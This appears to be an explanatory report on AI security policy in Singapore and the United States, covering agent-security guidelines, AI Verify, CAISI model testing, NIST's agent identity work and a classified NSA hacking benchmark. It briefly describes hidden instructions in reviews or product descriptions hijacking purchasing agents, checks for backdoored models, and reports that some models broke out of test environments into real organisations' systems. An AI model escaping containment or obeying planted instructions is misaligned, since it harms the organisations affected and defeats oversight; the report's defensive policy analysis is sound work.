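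Singapore's guidelines recommend that organisations assess their risks, prioritise them, choose measures against them and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CMS's *Singapore’s Cyber Security Agency issues security guidelines for AI systems* explains that the threats include data poisoning, inputs designed to mislead a model and queries that extract confidential information. Alston & Bird's *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* notes that the guidelines advise protecting the whole system, since one with a well-defended model can still have a poorly protected database.

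The agency published a draft addendum on AI agents in October 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI, prepare for post-quantum era*, the addendum's central method is to map an agent's workflow and look for places where an attacker could get in.

Suppose the travel company's agent takes a customer's request, reads hotel reviews, chooses a room and pays for it. A map of these steps highlights the reviews as a risk because anyone can write one. The company can then trace the path from the reviews to the payment and put a control between them, such as ordinary software that rejects any payment to an account that doesn't belong to a registered hotel. Such a map is more useful to a small team than a general instruction to resist attacks, but the team has to know its system well enough to draw it correctly.

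Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's addendum on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) confirms that the addendum's measures are voluntary and that CSA developed them with industry and foreign partners. Foreign companies could comment through bodies such as the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), which submitted its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025).

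In 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency extended its two cybersecurity certification marks for organisations, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust, to include AI security. An outside assessor can check a company's practices against them, but neither mark measures how often attacks on a particular chatbot succeed.

### AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the AI Verify testing framework in 2022. A foundation with industry members has maintained the software since 2023, and anyone can use it for free. AI Verify combines process checks with technical tests. For the process checks, a company answers questions and attaches evidence. The technical tests run on the company's own computers, so it doesn't have to hand over its model or data.

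The process checks cover 11 principles, including security, accountability and human oversight, but the original technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. If the travel company uses a model to spot fraudulent bookings, it can load the model into the software along with past bookings that it knows were fraudulent or genuine. The software calculates whether the model wrongly flags one group of customers more often than another, estimates which details influenced its decisions, and changes the data slightly to see how far accuracy falls. The company gets a report of the results, with no overall pass or fail.

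These tests suit models that classify or predict. For chatbots, the foundation released Project Moonshot in 2024. The tool runs sets of test questions and automated attacks against a large language model. Each company chooses which tests to run, so two companies that truthfully report using Moonshot may have done very different amounts of testing.

In a 2025 pilot, the foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that ready-made test data often don't fit a particular application. A general set of attacks, for instance, would probably contain no false hotel reviews, so the travel company would have to write its own.

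Singapore has also published tables, called crosswalks, that match AI Verify's checks to foreign and international frameworks. It published one with NIST in 2023 for the US agency's AI Risk Management Framework, and another in 2024 for ISO/IEC 42001. If a company has recorded for AI Verify who can shut down its model, it can look up where the same evidence belongs in the other framework. This reduces repeated paperwork for Singaporean companies that sell abroad. But a crosswalk shows only that two documents cover the same subject, and an ISO auditor may still ask for stronger evidence.

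### Training for Southeast Asia

Singapore also helps other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) build cybersecurity capacity. In 2018 it announced the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence, with S$30 million in funding over five years. The centre teaches officials about cyber strategy, law and international norms, trains national incident response teams and runs exercises with simulated attacks.

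The budget was S$6 million a year, or about S$670,000 for each of the nine other member states at the time. That can pay for courses and exercises but not for the salaries of a national response team. An official who returns from Singapore to an office with no staff or equipment will have little chance to use the training. The centre's original programme also predated ChatGPT and covered general cybersecurity, so it did little to prepare officials to test a chatbot.

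Officials who have trained together know whom to call when an attack spreads from one country to another, a benefit that a published guideline doesn't provide. The number of graduates doesn't measure this. A better test would be whether countries that sent people to the centre later warned one another faster, but no such comparison appears to exist.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | China | Singapore |
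|---|---|---|
| Easiest to check | Acceptable answers, refusals and records of data sources | Completed process checks and results of tests the company chose |
| Who checks | The company, then the regulator | The company, or a tester it hires |
| Main costs | Question banks, human review and delay before launch | Staff time, and a tester's fee if the company wants one |
| Main gap | No measured resistance to attacks | No duty to test and no minimum result |

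The checks in China's standard require a modest amount of work in themselves. For a text-only chatbot, people have to review at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At a minute each, that takes about 93 hours. Companies also have to update the question banks every month and have a person approve every item of the data that teaches the model to answer safely. The greatest burden may be not knowing how many rounds the regulator will want.

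Supporters of China's approach can point out that it reaches companies that would never volunteer. More than 1,200 services have gone through filing, which gave each developer a strong reason to build a test set and keep records. Sheehan and Singer describe technical standards as a lighter tool than new regulation because engineers can revise them often. Critics can object that the same process lets the government keep a chatbot offline for giving a politically unwelcome answer, and that the public can't tell whether a service was blocked for that reason or another. Another country could adopt the required records and pass marks without the list of forbidden opinions.

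Singapore's approach lets a company focus on the risks that matter for its own product. The travel company could skip a test of political answers and use the time to attack its payment agent with false reviews. The agency can also change its advice quickly, as it did for agents. But a careless competitor can skip the work, and customers would have trouble telling which company had done it. Singapore doesn't appear to publish how many companies follow the guidelines or how their systems perform, so outsiders can't tell whether voluntary advice has made AI systems there harder to attack.

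## US standards for AI agents and government testing of frontier models

The United States, like Singapore, relies on AI companies to volunteer. A small centre inside NIST tests new models when their developers agree, and NIST is helping industry write standards for AI agents. In June 2026 President Trump also gave the NSA the job of judging, by a secret method, which models are unusually good at hacking. Some members of Congress want more testing and more published results, but the administration has ruled out requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model.

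### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023 to study and test for the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it early access to their models. The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and priorities in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed institute the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has been CAISSI since October 2026.

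The centre's name no longer includes the word "safety", but much of its work has continued. NIST describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. They also look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in models from rival countries.

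Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

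Developers also give the testers versions of their models with weaker safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary chatbot to break into a power company's network, it will probably refuse, and the tester will not learn whether it could. Testing a version that rarely refuses shows what a criminal could do with the model after stealing it or getting around the safeguards.

Because the agreements are voluntary, the centre can warn a developer about a dangerous ability but can't stop the release.

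Outsiders also learn little unless the centre publishes its results. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June about press reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He argued that open results help other researchers and that the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The centre has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after those reports, so any such instruction was either temporary or limited to certain models.

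### Money and staff

The centre's budget is small compared with what its supporters think it needs. The table uses figures from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* and, for the president's request, the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

| Annual budget for the centre | Amount |
|---|---|
| What it received in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10 million |
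| What a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide | $20 million |
| What the president requested for 2027 | $27 million |
| What Obernolte thinks it will eventually need | About $100 million |

The $10 million for 2026 was part of $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026).

No current staff count appears to be public. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The president's request would support 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. It also includes $5 million for a programme to research frontier models and publish the results, although the administration reportedly restricted such publication two months later.

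AI is one of the few parts of NIST that would grow under the president's budget request. The request for the whole agency is $854 million, 54% less than in 2026. About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-time projects that Congress had added.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House that people who can test frontier models earn far more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". This would bring in people with recent experience of building AI, but some would soon leave for the companies whose models they had tested, and the centre would have to keep training replacements.

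The centre also lacks a secure legal basis, so a later administration could rename it again or close it. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, would establish the centre in law. The committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill that month. He withdrew an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, because nobody yet knew how much it would need.

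### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* on 17 February 2026. Agents could already work alone for hours, writing code, managing calendars and shopping. NIST thought businesses would hold back from using agents they couldn't trust, or agents that each worked with only a few websites and programs.

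The initiative has three parts, or "pillars". NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under each.

| Pillar | What the agencies do |
|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines; it also promotes US leadership in international standards bodies |
| Community-led protocols | NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from working together; the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software |
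| Research on security and identity | NIST studies how agents can prove who they are, and develops security tests that could help buyers compare products |

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. If 20 airlines each designed their own protocol for AI agents to book seats, a large AI company could write software for all 20, but a small one might manage only three. With a common protocol, each developer would need to write the software only once. But a flaw in that protocol would affect all 20 airlines, so its security is as important as its convenience.

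NIST gathered advice in three ways, one of which was a request for information published on 8 January, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the request's main topics as weaknesses specific to agents, human oversight, secure development, and monitoring. NIST (2026) asked developers, companies that use agents and security researchers to respond by 9 March with concrete examples and case studies.

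NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents and other software, and requested comments by 2 April. Pillsbury says this work may lead to a demonstration of how companies could use existing identity standards for agents. The third method was a series of online listening sessions in April about obstacles to using AI in finance, health care and education.

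### Proving who authorised an agent

Identity is a problem because an agent acts for someone else. Suppose Ana manages a dental practice and asks an agent to order gloves and masks from a wholesaler this week, for no more than $500. When the wholesaler receives the order, it needs to know which agent sent it, whether Ana authorised that agent, and whether the order is within her limits.

| How the agent signs in | What the wholesaler can tell | Main weakness |
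|---|---|---|
| With Ana's password | Only that someone used Ana's account | The agent can do anything Ana can, including changing the delivery address |
| With its own account | Which agent placed the order | Nothing shows that Ana asked for it |
| With its own account and a signed permission from Ana | Which agent placed the order, for whom and within what limits | Ana has to choose sensible limits |

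The third method could work as follows. Ana signs in to an identity service that the wholesaler trusts and approves the agent's request to spend up to $500 on supplies. The service creates a token, a short digital message that contains Ana's and the agent's identities, the spending limit and an expiry date. It adds a cryptographic signature, which becomes invalid if anyone changes the token. The agent sends the token with its order, and the wholesaler's software checks the signature and the limits before accepting the order.

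Many websites already use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth works well when an app does a few predictable things, such as reading a calendar. But an AI agent may decide during a task that it needs access its user didn't foresee, so the user has to either grant broad permission at the start or keep approving new requests.

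The problem gets harder when agents use other agents. Ana's agent might ask a second agent to compare prices. A safe rule is that an agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but never more, so the second agent might be able to read the wholesaler's catalogue but not buy anything. The wholesaler would also need a record of the chain from Ana to the first agent to the second, so that it could tell whose agent to block if something went wrong.

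Hidden instructions in a product description could still trick the agent into spending $490 on useless gloves. The wholesaler's software would accept the order because the token is genuine and the amount is under $500. A $200 limit would reduce Ana's loss further, but she would have to approve more orders herself.

### What the initiative has produced

The clearest result so far is *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, which covers the January request. It gives NIST's drafters an overview of what industry and researchers know about agent security, but it contains no requirements for companies. NIST doesn't appear to have published a finished standard or guideline on agent identity, or a demonstration based on the concept paper.

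Related work elsewhere in NIST is further along. The draft attack taxonomy of November 2026 focuses on agents, and the centre helped run Gray Swan's hijacking competition. But NIST plans to write its security controls for agents last, so Ana's wholesaler will probably have to choose an identity system before federal advice exists on how to secure one.

Pillsbury advised companies to take part early because NIST's voluntary documents often influence procurement rules and the expectations of financial regulators. In a few years, a bank's supervisor might therefore expect the bank to follow a guideline that is still voluntary.

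### How section 3 of the June order works

The initiative is mainly meant to protect agents and their users. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers the separate risk that someone could use a very capable model to attack others. (Section 2 led to Gold Eagle.) The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a way of identifying such models, and required them to consult NIST and several other offices.

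The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. They also decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting CISA and other officials. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It can also help choose those partners. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, but one purpose of early access is to protect critical infrastructure. A large bank, for example, might use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals exploit them with a similar model.

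In the order's text, the 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, though many accounts describe it as a review before public release. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30, ordinary customers would get the model after about two months.

Section 3(c) bars interpreting the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The NSA therefore can't use the section to forbid a release, even if a model scores far above the threshold. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the president could issue a different order. Companies that hope to sell AI to the government may also still face some informal pressure.

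Some critics doubt that the system is fully voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers can't refuse the label, even though they can decline to share their models. The NSA assigns the label using a test that the company can neither see nor contest. The label carries no direct legal penalty, but if it became known, customers or insurers might treat the model as dangerous.

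### The unpublished framework

A framework exists but isn't public. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying it "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026), the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, which the administration didn't plan to publish. The order requires a classified benchmark but doesn't require the framework to be secret.

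People who attended the meetings described parts of the government's testing plan to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The plan covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which would make the results more relevant to the finished product but leave less time to fix a problem.

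The framework leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. This exclusion is its most questionable feature, because a developer can switch off a closed model or add safeguards later but can't recall copies of an open one. A test before release would be especially valuable for an open model. The government can test open models after release without the developer's help, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by then attackers have them too. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the exclusion will be harder to defend as open models catch up with closed ones. There are two arguments for the exclusion: foreign developers might ignore the programme anyway, and a review could burden small American teams that release their work for free.

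It is less clear whether the system is working yet. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model. "Access" could range from using a company's online service to running a copy on a government network. Campus Technology reported the same month that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

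Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy had gone to court over it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right had also asked for publication. Large developers saw the rules early, while most open-source developers did not. A small company that expects to train a powerful model next year can't plan for a review whose terms it hasn't read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and the administration doesn't appear to have published it since.

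### What a secret benchmark can and cannot do

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and an agent with internet access could look up the answers. Publishing some realistic tests might also reveal flaws in software that people still use, or methods that American spies use. A secret test can help the government decide which models need attention and warn power grid operators about them.

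But a standards committee can't refer to a test that its members can't read. A company can't run the test on its own model, and another laboratory can't repeat the measurement to check for mistakes. The benchmark also measures how well a model attacks other systems, so even if the NSA published every score, Ana would learn nothing about how well her agent resists hidden instructions.

Mistakes are likely near the threshold. If the benchmark had 100 equally difficult, independent tasks and a model had to solve 50 to be covered, a model with a 45% chance of solving each task would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 50. These numbers are invented, but every test with a limited number of tasks has this problem. A developer that knew the number of tasks and the margin of error could reasonably ask for another test, but under the order it may not learn even its own score.

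The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The NSA may also gain from its own decisions, since developers may offer it early access to models once it labels them. The agency is already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, according to the New York Times, as cited by Defense One. Nobody has shown that this has affected its judgement, and few other agencies know as much about hacking.

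The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and trained staff, and are financially independent of AI developers. But they depend on the government, and several already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They might catch technical errors but would be less convincing as critics of the NSA. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that organisations such as regional banks could tell whether they qualify for early access.

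The government could keep the questions currently in use secret but publish more of the method, including the kinds of task, the number of attempts a model gets and the margin of error. It could also release old questions once they are no longer useful, as examination boards do with past papers. With that information, a standards committee could design a similar public test, though its scores might not match the NSA's. NIST already publishes guidance on evaluation methods, including a report on the statistics of testing language models and a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

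### The dispute over compulsory testing

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke out of test environments and into real organisations' systems. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices in October for preventing and responding to such incidents.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, went further in a letter that same month, asking for CAISSI to lead the development of measurable standards for advanced AI (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The standards would also cover the places where companies build and test their models, including protection against agents that escape. The senators want CAISSI and the national laboratories to become federal test sites,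 with more specialists and access for universities and other qualified testers.

AI companies currently choose most of their own outside testers and decide how long those testers have access. Invited testers can still do honest and useful work. Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress that his team had investigated one of the summer's break-ins at OpenAI's invitation. Non-disclosure agreements limited what the team could discuss, although it could publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks.

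According to CyberScoop, the senators want new regulations as well as standards. But many of their requests, such as hiring specialists and opening test sites, would not force companies to submit models for testing. Making tests mandatory would probably require a new law.

The administration's main argument against licensing is that it would slow innovation. A developer that released a model every three months would spend a third of its time waiting if each one needed a 30-day review. The wait might be longer if the government couldn't hire enough testers. Large companies could withstand the delay more easily than small ones. A licensing office might also block a harmless model because officials would get more blame for approving a dangerous one than for delaying a useful one.

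Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that companies have the strongest reason to avoid voluntary tests when they suspect a model is dangerous or are racing a competitor, which is when testing matters most. This argument has some merit, but five of the largest developers already have agreements with CAISI. A legal duty would mainly prevent them from withdrawing from the testing or limiting it when the results were embarrassing. It would change more for companies that have never signed an agreement.

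Besides licensing and voluntary testing, Congress could require developers to let CAISI test their most capable models and publish a summary of the results, without giving anyone the power to block a release. A developer could still release a risky model, but its customers would know about the results. Federal agencies could also refuse to buy untested models. This wouldn't require a new licensing law, though it would have little effect on a developer that didn't want government customers. NIST reports that CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations of AI during procurement.

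### The Clayton task force

President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, after meeting the heads of large AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

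The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started the 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. The group also asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks and other dangerous uses, and control of and accountability for models. The last subject could include compulsory tests, but the charter doesn't commit the administration to a position on them.

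CISA appears to have no public role in the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the agency had been left out of public discussions of the task force, and experts warned that this could make it harder to work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA has regional staff who advise water companies and hospitals, while the director of national intelligence mainly oversees spy agencies. A water company that wanted to tell the government what it could afford to fix would normally talk to CISA. The agency's staff may still be advising the task force in private, though after staff cuts it may have few people to send. CISA also has its own duties under section 3.
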